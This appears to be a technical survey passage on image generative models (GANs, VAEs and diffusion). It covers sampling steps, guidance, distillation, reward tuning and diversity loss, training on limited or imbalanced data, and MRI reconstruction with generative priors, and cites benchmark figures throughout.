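For the latest generators, a low FID is weak evidence about coverage. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes a one-step model with an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet, below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. The score can therefore no longer be used to tell whether a model still fails to generate some kinds of image, such as a tench without an angler holding it.

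## Sampling choices in diffusion models: steps, guidance, distillation and tuning

Besides fidelity and diversity, users want speed. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) started from the problem that no model family offered all three. GANs and VAEs need only one network run per image, but GANs drop modes and VAEs blur, while diffusion models had quality and coverage but were slow. Since then, engineers have cut hundreds of sampling steps to a handful, or to one, and added guidance and reward tuning to make individual images look better. Cutting steps, guidance and reward tuning can each reduce diversity.

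The 2021 paper attributed slow sampling to the assumption that the slightly cleaner image at each step is a draw from a Gaussian, which is accurate only when the step is very small. In the earlier example with data at −3 and 3, a value of 0.48 at α = 0.25 has a 68% chance of having come from 3 and a 32% chance of having come from −3, and no single Gaussian describes both possibilities. The paper instead uses a GAN for each step, which can produce either result, so the steps can be much larger. It reports sampling orders of magnitude faster than the original diffusion models with competitive quality and diversity, and better mode coverage than traditional GANs. This was early evidence that the trilemma came from how people built the models and was not a fixed limit.

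### How many steps are enough

Researchers measure the compute needed to generate an image by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the network runs. Guidance usually doubles the NFE, so a guided model with 250 steps has an NFE of 500.

Taking too few steps leaves some samples between modes, which mainly hurts fidelity. Coverage falls less. When Dhariwal and Nichol cut the steps in their guided ImageNet model from 250 to 25, recall fell by only 0.03. Better samplers have made sampling with few steps more accurate. The simplest samplers treat the path from noise to image as straight within each step, whereas samplers such as DPM-Solver++ use earlier predictions to estimate how the path curves. Early diffusion models commonly took 1,000 steps, but the best diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in the R3GAN comparison needed only 35 network evaluations.

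Once the steps are small enough, the remaining error comes from the network itself, and more steps cannot remove it, as in the three-Gaussian experiment by Aithal and colleagues. On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues list a guided model with an FID of 2.44 at 1,000 steps, one with 2.27 at 250 steps, and one with 1.13 at 50 steps. These models differ in architecture and training, so the list does not show how adding steps affects a single model, but it suggests that beyond about 50 steps, other design choices matter more.

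Extra computing can instead be used to generate many candidates from different starting noises and keep some of them. The effect depends on the selection rule. In *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models*, Astolfi, Careil and colleagues (2024) kept the images with the highest CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. This improved realism and prompt match but reduced diversity.

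A search that also rewards variety increases diversity instead. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested one such search, Group Inference, on FLUX.1-dev, a widely used text-to-image model. Sets of eight ordinary samples from the same prompt had an average Vendi score of 2.77 out of a possible 8. Choosing the eight from 64 candidates raised the score to 3.37, and choosing from 128 raised it to 3.61, with almost no change in CLIP score. Generation time rose from 1.59 seconds to 2.86 and 4.55 seconds, respectively.

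### Distilling many steps into one

Distillation trains a fast student to imitate a slow diffusion model, the teacher. In distribution matching distillation, the student turns noise into an image x in one or a few steps, and training moves x in the direction

teacher's score at x − student's score at x

The teacher's score minus the score of a second diffusion model, which is continually retrained on the student's output, gives the direction in which the reverse KL between student and teacher falls fastest. Because the reverse KL averages over the student's own samples, a mode that the student never produces affects training only through the scores at points where the student already has samples.

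That influence can be extremely weak. Suppose the teacher covers two equal Gaussian modes at −3 and 3, and the student produces only the right-hand one. At x = 3 their scores differ by about 0.00000009, so almost nothing moves the student towards the missing mode. Distribution matching distillation reduces this problem by adding noise to x before comparing the scores. At α = 0.25, where the modes overlap, the difference at the centre of the student's mode is 0.37 and points towards the missing mode. Noise helps far less when the missing mode is rare. If that mode held only 1% of the data, the difference would be about 0.005.

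Adversarial distillation trains a discriminator to tell the student's images from real ones, usually alongside a loss that keeps the student close to its teacher. As in any GAN, the weakness is that the discriminator scores each image on how real it looks, regardless of what else the student generates.

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, found that distilled models produce less varied images than their teachers. Yadav, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, report this loss for a version of SDXL distilled by distribution matching. The average distance between images of the same prompt, measured with the DreamSim network, was 22% lower for the student (0.264) than for the teacher (0.337).

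The student could still generate the missing images. Gandikota and Bau transferred controls for particular concepts from the teacher to the student without retraining, and they restored the lost diversity by using the teacher for only the first step. The first steps set the overall structure and the later ones mostly refine detail, so a student that starts with a typical layout has little chance to vary it afterwards.

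The evidence against adversarial distillation is less direct. Astolfi and colleagues compared SDXL with its adversarially distilled version, SDXL-Turbo. When they scored images prompt by prompt, Turbo's were slightly less realistic and considerably less diverse. They attribute this to the adversarial loss, but Turbo also generates in far fewer steps, and the comparison does not separate the two possible causes.

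### One step without a teacher

One-step models trained from scratch have improved quickly. In the ImageNet comparison by Deng and colleagues, a consistency model has an FID of 34.2, and later methods reach 10.6, 3.4 and then 1.7. Their own drifting model, from February 2026, reaches 1.54. FIDs this low are weak evidence about coverage, but Deng and colleagues also measured precision and recall.

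Training a drifting model moves each generated image x by

weighted average of (y − x) over real images y − weighted average of (y′ − x) over other generated images y′

The weights fall with distance as exp(−distance/τ), where τ sets the range of influence. Real images attract x and other generated images repel it. When the real and generated distributions match, the attraction and repulsion cancel and x stays where it is.

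If a generator collapses, the modes it has left empty still attract its samples. In the earlier example with data at −3 and 3, suppose every generated sample is at 3. The samples don't repel each other, because they coincide, but with τ = 3 the real data pull them about 0.7 to the left. With τ = 0.5, the pull is less than 0.0001. The method therefore needs a measure of distance in which different kinds of image are not too far apart. Deng and colleagues compute distances between features from a pretrained vision network, and could not make the method work on ImageNet without one.

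| Model, ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels | Recall | Precision | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting, on compressed images | 0.62 | 0.79–0.80 | 1 |
| Drifting, on pixels | 0.56–0.58 | 0.81–0.82 | 1 |
| SiT, guided | 0.59 | 0.83 | 500 |
| DiT, guided | 0.57 | 0.83 | 500 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1 |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1 |

The drifting models match the recall of guided diffusion with one five-hundredth of the network runs. Their precision is nearly as high as DiT's, so scattered bad samples, which can also raise recall, are unlikely to be the main reason for the match. The comparison slightly favors the drifting models because guidance had already lowered the recall of DiT and SiT. Even so, this is the best evidence against the trilemma, since one-step sampling no longer has to mean low coverage on ImageNet classes. Deng and colleagues did not test text prompts,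 where most users notice the lack of variety.

### Guidance at some steps and not others

Guidance shifts a trained model's balance between diversity and fidelity more than any other setting discussed here. In the ImageNet benchmarks, for example, the strongest classifier guidance roughly halved ADM's recall.

Astolfi and colleagues varied classifier-free guidance in text-to-image models, starting from γ = 1.01, which is almost no guidance. Prompt match improved most between γ = 1.01 and γ = 3. Diversity usually fell as guidance rose. In most models realism stopped improving beyond γ = 7.5, and in several it then got worse, so raising guidance above 7.5 mostly reduces diversity while matching the prompt only slightly better.

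The best guidance scale also depends on the metric. Deng and colleagues got their lowest FID with a scale of 1, but the Fréchet distance on DINO features fell from 143.4 to 96.5 when they raised the scale to 2.

Limited-interval guidance, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies guidance only at middling noise levels. The earlier closed-form model of guidance shows why leaving out the noisiest steps should help. Put a rarer mode with 25% of the data at −3 and the other at 3, with N(0, 1) as the unconditional model and γ = 3. If guidance is off until the signal reaches a given α, the rarer mode keeps this share of the samples:

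| Guidance begins at | Share of the rarer mode |
|---|---|
| α = 0 (guidance at every step) | 12% |
| α = 0.1 | 17% |
| α = 0.2 | 21% |
| α = 0.3 | 23% |
| α = 0.5 | 25% |

At α = 0.3 the image is still 91% noise by variance, but most samples are already heading towards one of the two modes. Guidance that starts at this point can still exaggerate features but can hardly change the proportion of samples in each mode.

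Condition-annealed diffusion sampling (CADS) also acts early in sampling. It adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt and reduces that noise as sampling proceeds, so the first steps use a vague, slightly different version of the prompt for each image, and the last steps use the original.

*Initialization is Half the Battle* (Li, Liu and Kawaguchi, 2026) tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten images per ImageNet class. The table also includes the paper's own method, DivIn, which changes the starting noise.

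| Method | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Vendi | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 0.833 | 0.503 | 0.596 | 4.27 | 16.7 |
| CADS | 0.832 | 0.528 | 0.598 | 4.38 | 16.4 |
| Limited-interval guidance | 0.826 | 0.564 | 0.597 | 4.59 | 15.5 |
| DivIn | 0.825 | 0.569 | 0.597 | 4.69 | 16.2 |
| DivIn with limited-interval guidance | 0.825 | 0.576 | 0.599 | 4.73 | 15.9 |

Limited-interval guidance improved recall and FID with hardly any loss of precision, but coverage did not change in any row. Recall and the Vendi score both rise when samples spread further apart, even if no more real photographs have a generated neighbour. The lower FID suggests that some of the improvement is real, though probably less than recall alone implies.

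The same technique increased diversity very little on FLUX.1-dev, where Bhat and colleagues measured a Vendi score of 2.88 with it and 2.77 without. The developers of FLUX.1-dev trained it to imitate guided output directly, so much of its low diversity may come from its weights, which a change of schedule does not alter.

CADS can also fail badly on distilled models. On SD3.5 Turbo, which takes four steps, Yadav and colleagues found that it raised the Vendi score for ten images from 2.5 to 5.9, but lowered the CLIP score from 26.8 to 22.6 and nearly doubled a measure of distance from real photographs. The added variety came largely from images that no longer matched the prompt.

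Autoguidance steers sampling away from the prediction of a smaller or less trained version of the same model, given the same prompt, instead of the unconditional prediction. Both versions are trained to generate the same images, so the difference between their predictions should mostly reflect the weaker one's mistakes rather than what distinguishes the prompt from others. In principle, this corrects errors without favouring the most typical images. The 50-step model with an FID of 1.13 used autoguidance, but that score alone is not enough to tell how much variety it preserved.

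### Tuning towards a reward

Many developers tune a trained image model with reinforcement learning. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of images, scores each output, and tuning raises the average score. If β is the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original, the best possible tuned model has a density proportional to

original density of x · exp(reward of x / β)

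Small differences in reward can therefore become large differences in frequency. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.02 higher. With β = 0.01, the higher-scoring style's share rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.005, it rises to 98%.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev by several methods, using the reward model HPS-v2.1, and gave each version 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, styles, layouts or lighting. A lower face score means more varied faces. GenEval tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested numbers and colours.

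| Version | Reward | Faces (lower is better) | Styles | Layout | Lighting and tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

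The two methods that raised the reward most lost variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO kept only a quarter of the original style coverage. It also became worse at following prompts, so it did not simply trade diversity for quality. Chen and colleagues describe near-identical faces where the prompts specified different ones, and a uniform look where the prompt specified black and white. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also treats unrecognisable content and reduced diversity as known results of optimising a reward too far.

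SRPO kept most of its variety, but its reward ended below that of the untuned model, so it may have avoided the problem by optimising this reward less. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133 and its GenEval score from 0.517 to 0.636, but the main reward improved less.

Chen and colleagues propose D²-Align as a remedy. They had noticed that HPS-v2.1 favours glossy images, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the scores it gave these images. D²-Align learns a more general correction, a shift in the reward model's representation of the prompt, and then tunes the generator on the corrected reward. It improved both the reward and the four diversity scores. However, the same group designed the method and the diversity test, and the test measures whether a model follows requests for variety, not how varied its images are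 when the prompt leaves the choice open.

### Audits of released models

An audit of finished systems reflects the combined effect of all these choices. Astolfi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and SDXL-Turbo on captions from MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs. They measured prompt match by having a vision-language model answer questions about each image. They tried many settings for each model and kept those on the Pareto front, where no other setting was better on both of the qualities being compared.

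Newer models matched the prompt better or looked more realistic, but their output was less diverse. SDXL matched prompts best, and the two older models had the most varied output. Comparing models across guidance scales is more informative than comparing each at its default, because it shows that no tested setting gave SDXL the diversity of its predecessors. But an audit cannot show whether the data, the architecture or the tuning caused the change.

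Astolfi and colleagues also used photographs of household objects from six world regions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, generally gave the best combinations of realism and diversity. Regional differences grew as realism rose, and results were worst for Africa and West Asia. SDXL had narrowed Africa's gap with Europe and the Americas in prompt match and diversity, but the distilled SDXL-Turbo lost most of that gain.

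Tests from 2026 suggest that later systems still produce little variety for a fixed prompt. Li and colleagues found an average Vendi score of 1.80 for four images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Yadav and colleagues found scores of 2.79 for ten images from the one-step FLUX.1-schnell and 2.53 for ten from the four-step SD3.5 Turbo, so more steps do not guarantee more variety. The two studies used different prompts and feature extractors, so scores from one cannot be ranked against scores from the other. Neither measured how varied real photographs with the same captions would be, so the right score is unknown. A later section covers a more practical test, which trains classifiers on newer models' images.

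### Restoring variety at sampling time

Several recent methods try to recover variety without retraining. DivIn, from Li and colleagues, starts from the idea that some starting noises are pulled towards the prompt's most typical image more strongly than others. It measures the pull as the distance between the clean images that the model predicts with and without the prompt. It then moves the noise x towards a weaker pull:

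new x = x − η · (τ · gradient of the pull + x) + √(2η) · fresh noise

Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the effect. The "+ x" term and the fresh noise keep the result close to an ordinary Gaussian draw. One update adds about 3% to the generation time.

Li and colleagues found that prompts with a stronger pull produced less varied images, with a correlation of −0.4 over 1,000 prompts. This is weak support, since a very specific prompt would both pull harder and allow less variety. A control experiment is more convincing. With τ = 0, which leaves only the random changes to the noise, recall was 0.500, the same as for standard sampling. Recall rose to 0.569 at τ = 0.6 and 0.607 at τ = 1, while precision fell from 0.839 to 0.825 and 0.807.

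Bhat and colleagues' method changes the network's internal features instead. During the first fifth of sampling, it pushes apart the features of all the images in a batch, then passes them through the same layer again to bring them back towards values the network normally produces. The method cannot help when images are generated one at a time.

STRIDE is designed for models that sample in one or a few steps. It adds smooth random noise to an image's features, but only along the directions in which those features already vary most. Without this restriction, adding noise to the features of FLUX.1-schnell made its images slightly less varied.

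In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) optimise the starting noises directly. They repeatedly generate four images, score the set for diversity and quality, and adjust the noises to improve both scores. According to Yadav and colleagues, the method takes about fifteen forward passes per batch.

| Method and model | Images per prompt | Vendi, before → after | Quality or prompt match, before → after |
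|---|---|---|---|
| DivIn, SD 3.5 Medium | 4 | 1.80 → 1.86 | ImageReward 0.544 → 0.534 |
| Feature self-guidance (Bhat and colleagues), FLUX.1-dev | 8 | 2.77 → 3.57 | CLIP score 32.4 → 32.1 |
| STRIDE, FLUX.1-schnell | 10 | 2.79 → 3.27 | HPSv2 0.293 → 0.283 |
| STRIDE, SD3.5 Turbo | 10 | 2.53 → 2.91 | HPSv2 0.290 → 0.289 |
| Noise optimisation (Harrington and colleagues), FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 2.01 → 2.75 | HPSv2 0.304 → 0.293 |

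ImageReward and HPSv2 both predict human preference. The rows come from different tests, so only the changes within a row mean much. Feature self-guidance has the best balance of gain and generation time. It nearly matches a search through 128 candidates, but takes 1.70 seconds instead of 4.55. DivIn's gain on the newer model is small.

On SDXL-Turbo, noise optimisation raised the DreamSim distance, which Harrington and colleagues did not optimise in this test, from 0.262 to 0.457. It also raised HPSv2, and it raised the Vendi score from 2.00 to 4.00, the maximum for four images. The HPSv2 and Vendi results look even better than those in the table, but they are weaker evidence than the DreamSim result because the optimisation targeted HPSv2 and a diversity score closely related to Vendi.

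Harrington and colleagues achieved part of this with much less computation by shifting the starting noise slightly towards broad patterns, without any optimisation. Natural images have more broad variation than fine variation, but ordinary starting noise has equal amounts of both. On FLUX.1-schnell, the shift raised the DreamSim distance from 0.307 to 0.362 and lowered HPSv2 from 0.304 to 0.297. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, noise of this kind gave FLUX.1-schnell a Vendi score of 3.44, compared with 3.27 for STRIDE, but it moved the images further from real photographs, whereas STRIDE brought them slightly closer.

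All of these methods reduce image quality when applied too strongly. With ten updates instead of one, DivIn's recall rose from 0.569 to 0.609, but its FID worsened from 16.2 to 17.0. SAIL, an older way of choosing starting noise, reached the highest recall in the comparison by Li and colleagues, 0.626, at its most aggressive setting, but its FID there was 27.1 and its pictures of German shepherds were full of high-frequency noise.

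## Robustness to distribution shift and imperfect data

Most of the tests so far trained models on large, fairly clean datasets and evaluated them on the same kind of image. Researchers use "robust" for several unrelated properties: training reliably, coping with few, unbalanced or faulty examples, and staying useful on images unlike the training data. A model family can do well on one and badly on another, and hardly any experiments compare GANs, VAEs and diffusion models together.

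### Settings and random seeds

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues gave seven kinds of GAN and a VAE equal tuning budgets and similar networks. For each model and image set, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and penalty weights. They then retrained the model 50 times with the best combination, using different random seeds. The table gives some of the FIDs as mean ± standard deviation.

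| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN maximising log D(G(z)) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least-squares GAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

The GANs were extremely sensitive to their settings, and none was clearly more stable than the others. With good settings, the random seed usually mattered much less. However, the spreads exclude outlier runs, which were mostly severe mode collapses or failed training. The least-squares GAN had outlier runs on both MNIST and CelebA. The VAE had the worst FID on every image set, and its scores were not consistently steadier than the GANs'.

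With enough tuning, a supposedly weak GAN could beat a better one tuned on a small budget. Some published gains may therefore reflect the amount of tuning.

Later GANs differ widely in stability. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) reports that about half of its BigGAN runs failed to converge, while its StyleGAN2 runs reached nearly identical FIDs. The diffusion runs by Dufour and colleagues, described earlier, typically varied by about 1.3%. None of these studies gave GANs and diffusion models the same tuning budget, so they do not measure how much easier diffusion models are to train.

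### Small training sets

With few training images, a GAN's discriminator learns to recognise the individual photographs. Karras and colleagues tracked this in StyleGAN2 by recording the discriminator's scores. The scores of real and generated images overlapped early in training but later drifted apart, and held-out real photographs began to score like generated ones. The discriminator's feedback then stopped being useful and FID rose, which happened sooner with fewer images. A smaller discriminator did not prevent this and generally made the results worse.

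Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) randomly shifts, rotates and recolours both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. The generator may then learn to produce rotated images. If the training code turned every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, the results would not show which way up the originals were. If it applies these random turns to only 80% of images, 40% of the results are upright and 20% are in each of the other three positions. A generator can match those proportions only by making upright images.

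ADA adjusts the probability of augmentation during training. It aims for an average sign of 0.6 in the discriminator's scores for training images, so about 80% of these images score as real. The next table shows ADA's effect on the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which is similar to FID but more reliable for small sets. Values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Training set | Images | Without ADA | With ADA |
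|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art | 1,336 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 89.8 | 2.9 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Starting from a generator already trained on other images also helped, lowering KID on the museum faces to 3.2 without ADA and 0.8 with it. The variety of the earlier training images seemed to matter more than their subject, since a generator trained on dogs was as good a starting point for human faces as one trained on other human faces.

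ADA did not fully prevent overfitting on the smallest datasets. With 2,000 faces, the augmentation probability rose past the safe level and FID began to worsen. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) overstates ADA's effect when it repeats the original claim that overfitting no longer occurred, even on small datasets. With 140,000 faces, every kind of augmentation was harmful.

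Diffusion models have no discriminator to overfit, but they copy the training set when trained for a long time on few images. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained networks on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger training sets delayed copying and improved the best quality reached before it began. Larger networks also reached better quality but began copying sooner.

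*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found the proportional delay reported by Bonnaire and colleagues in several other image and text diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger networks can memorise larger training sets before they start to generalise. How much this matters probably depends on when training stops. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halved both the time needed for good samples and the time until copying began, so the smallest training set that left a gap between these times hardly changed.

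FID does not detect when a model copies its training images. Marion and Wu measured it against both training images and unseen test images, and the two values stayed almost equal while the model went from making new images to making copies.

Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) compared a diffusion model with StyleGAN in *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*. They generated 1,000 images from each model, found the most similar training image for each one, and averaged the pixel correlations between these pairs.

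| Training set | Correlation, diffusion | Correlation, StyleGAN | FID, diffusion | FID, StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,478 brain MRI slices | 0.985 | 0.930 | 15.9 | 44.9 |
| 91,271 brain MRI slices | 0.957 | 0.919 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| 5,216 chest X-rays | 0.853 | 0.844 | 53.8 | 33.1 |
| 1,300 chest X-rays | 0.879 | 0.838 | 57.5 | 54.7 |

The diffusion model copied more in all four tests, and the model with the highest correlation also had the lowest FID in the table. The brain sets were effectively much smaller than they look, because the slices came from only 313 and 1,195 patients and neighbouring slices are nearly alike. Copying may not explain the whole gap, since the diffusion images also correlated more strongly with test images that neither model had trained on. The gap was tiny on the larger X-ray set. The experiment did not include a VAE or a GAN trained with ADA.

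### Rare classes

Most real datasets are long-tailed, with many images of a few classes and few images of the rest. Suppose a dataset has ten classes whose sizes fall by a constant factor from 5,000 images to 50, for a total of about 12,400. The rarest class is 0.4% of the data, and about three in four training batches of 64 images contain none of it.

In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) found that GANs trained on long-tailed data either collapsed or missed classes. One remedy uses a classifier to estimate how often the generator makes each class, then penalises unequal shares. A second restrains the growth of certain normalisation parameters in the network, because sharp growth in them coincided with collapse. This greatly improved the results, but on large datasets the generator began to mix up classes. A third method, NoisyTwins, gives each class its own region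 of latent space and trains the generator to keep images true to their class but varied within it. It made StyleGAN work on long-tailed datasets with about a thousand classes.

Class imbalance also affects diffusion models. In 2023, Qin and colleagues reported that models trained on long-tailed datasets generated poorer and less varied samples for rare classes, with severe mode collapse in some. They added a penalty that adjusts the model towards equal class frequencies.

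The simplest way to rebalance is to draw every class equally often during training. In the ten-class example, this raises the rarest class from 0.4% to 10% of each batch. Each of its 50 images comes up about 25 times as often as before, and 100 times as often as an image of the most common class. Rebalancing can restore the class's share of the output, but it doesn't add poses or colours missing from those 50 images. The repetition also makes it easier for a discriminator to overfit or a diffusion model to copy training images.

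Guidance can make rare images within a class even rarer in a model's output, even when all classes are equally frequent. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (Singh, Verma and Ojha, 2026) reverses the classifier's gradient to push samples towards less typical images, and adds a second gradient, computed on the predicted clean image, to keep them realistic. Strengthening the reversed gradient raised recall but lowered fidelity, and strengthening the second had the opposite effect. With a suitable balance of the two, the method improved ADM's recall on 64-pixel ImageNet at a similar FID and without retraining. At 256 pixels, the paper's only evidence for the method is example images.

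These studies test remedies within one model family. The informal six-digit experiment by kvfrans is the only one described in these sections that compares all three families on unbalanced data. In that experiment, the VAE reproduced the unequal frequencies best and the GAN collapsed.

### Contaminated data

Broad coverage is a drawback when some of the training data are wrong. Suppose that 95% of the data come from N(0, 1) and the other 5% are errors from N(20, 1). The single Gaussian with the lowest forward KL is N(1, 20), and about half its samples fall outside the range from −3 to 3, which contains almost all the good data. The reverse KL of N(0, 1) is only 0.05 nats, so a model can ignore the errors with little penalty, but it can also drop rare valid data, such as images of a rare dog breed, with the same small penalty.

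A more flexible GAN, VAE or diffusion model would reproduce the good data and the errors in their original proportions. A training objective that compares only distributions cannot distinguish a rare but valid image from a rare mistake.

Engineers can train better models when they know how the data was corrupted. In 2018, Bora and colleagues showed that a GAN can learn the clean distribution if the training code corrupts generated images in the same way as the real ones, a result that Karras and colleagues build on. The corruption must leave enough information to recover the distribution, but individual images need not be recoverable. Blacking out 90% of the images at random meets this condition, because the remaining 10% still contain each kind of image in the correct proportion. In 2023, Daras and colleagues pursued a similar aim by training diffusion models on images with missing pixels.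 These results concern known corruption and do not establish which model family handles unknown errors better.

### Why unfamiliar images can look likely

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that VAEs and other likelihood models often fail to give a low probability to images unlike their training data. They trained the models on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, and the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

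A simple model shows how this can happen without any training error. A small colour image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colours). Suppose that the values in the training data are independent draws from N(0, 1), and that the model has learned this exactly. Foreign images with the same mean but a variance of only 0.25 have an average log-density higher by

½ · 3,072 · (1 − 0.25) = 1,152 nats

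The model would almost never generate such an image. The model's density is highest at the centre, but the centre takes up so little of the space that nearly all samples lie much further out. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the house-number images, whose pixel values average about the same as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less.

Later methods correct for this. Serrà and colleagues found that likelihood largely tracks how simple an image is, so they adjusted it using the image's size after ordinary compression. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, which flags values that are too high as well as too low.

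Diffusion models' likelihood estimates also depend strongly on image complexity, so a high likelihood for house numbers is little evidence that a model generates a good range of animals. Goodier and Campbell showed this dependence in 2023 and proposed a correction. Graham and colleagues avoided likelihood by adding noise to an image and measuring how well the model restored it, since a model tends to restore unfamiliar images less accurately. Likelihood tests cannot be applied to ordinary GANs, which provide no density.

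### Reconstructing scans of unfamiliar anatomy

Generative models can also fill in missing measurements. An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image. To shorten a scan, it can record only some of them, such as a quarter, and leave software to estimate the rest. An end-to-end network learns to turn these incomplete measurements directly into images. A generative prior instead learns what complete scans look like, and the software then searches for a plausible scan that agrees with the measurements.

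Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, trained a score-based model, a close relative of a diffusion model, on 14,539 brain slices. To reconstruct a scan, they start from noise and repeatedly update the image x:

new x = x + η · (prior's score at x + Aᴴ(y − Ax) / v) + √(2η) · fresh noise

Here y denotes the measurements, A converts an image into measurements, and Aᴴ converts the mismatch back into a change to the image. η is the step size, and v determines how closely the image must fit the measurements.

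Reconstruction can work on a knee scan even if the prior was trained only on brain scans, because accurate measurements override the prior. If the prior for one value is N(0, 1) and the scanner measures 5 with an error of about 0.1, the average estimate is 4.95. If the scanner doesn't measure that value and nothing else constrains it, the average stays at 0.

Jalal and colleagues proved that a poorly matched prior requires only slightly more measurements when the measurements are random and Gaussian. If the prior assigns abdominal scans a total probability of one in a billion, the number of extra measurements is proportional to log(10⁹), which is about 21. The theorem does not cover MRI, whose frequency measurements can miss the information needed to correct the prior.

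Their experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. They compared the brain prior with two end-to-end networks (MoDL and E2E-VarNet), an untrained network fitted to each scan, and a classical wavelet method. On abdominal scans, the brain prior, MoDL and the wavelet method kept their quality, but E2E-VarNet and the untrained network got much worse. Knees were harder for every method, and the brain prior did best when the scanner recorded a half or a quarter of the data. It also reconstructed a torn meniscus, a knee injury that no brain scan contains. In a small blind comparison, two radiologists and an imaging researcher ranked the brain prior's knee scans best and its brain and abdominal scans level with the others. The brain prior took 16 minutes per scan, compared with seconds for the end-to-end networks.

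Several recent tests support this result under other changes:

- *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested a compact diffusion prior on brain scans that differed from its training data in both anatomy and contrast. It beat total variation, a classical method that favours smooth regions, by about 2 decibels, which corresponds to 37% less squared error. An end-to-end network did worse than the diffusion prior.
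- *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (2026) used a knee prior for brains and a brain prior for knees. Some samplers gave repeated reconstructions that disagreed even about what the scanner had measured. Fixing those values reduced the disagreement by a factor of 3.5 to 7.9 on knees, with no loss in a standard similarity score.
- *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025) used one prior for newborns' scans at two levels of missing data without retuning it. This tests a change in the measurements rather than in anatomy.
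- *Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024) addressed changes in resolution, and found that training on varied resolutions worked better than interpolation.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) offers an explanation for why a prior trained on one kind of image can work on another. Knee and brain MRI, CT scans and photographs of celebrities differ as whole images, but their small patches follow similar distributions, so a prior that has learned mostly local structure can transfer between them. In the paper, smaller models gave more robust reconstructions than larger ones. Smaller models normally generate worse images, so the prior with the best samples is not necessarily the best one for an unfamiliar scan.

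None of these comparisons includes a GAN prior. Earlier GAN-based methods searched for the latent code whose generated image best fitted the measurements. A generator that makes only brain images cannot produce a knee from any code, so there is good reason to expect this search to fail on knee scans. Jalal and colleagues say this older approach is known to do poorly on unfamiliar images, but their results show an advantage only over end-to-end and classical methods.

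### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label y given an image x. A generative classifier learns how likely the image is under each label and applies Bayes' rule:

predicted label = the y with the largest log p(x|y) + log p(y)

A diffusion model does not give log p(x|y) directly, so its denoising error serves as a substitute. The program adds noise to the image, runs the network once for each possible label, and measures how accurately the network predicts the noise. It repeats this with many draws of noise and picks the label with the lowest average error, assuming the labels are equally common.

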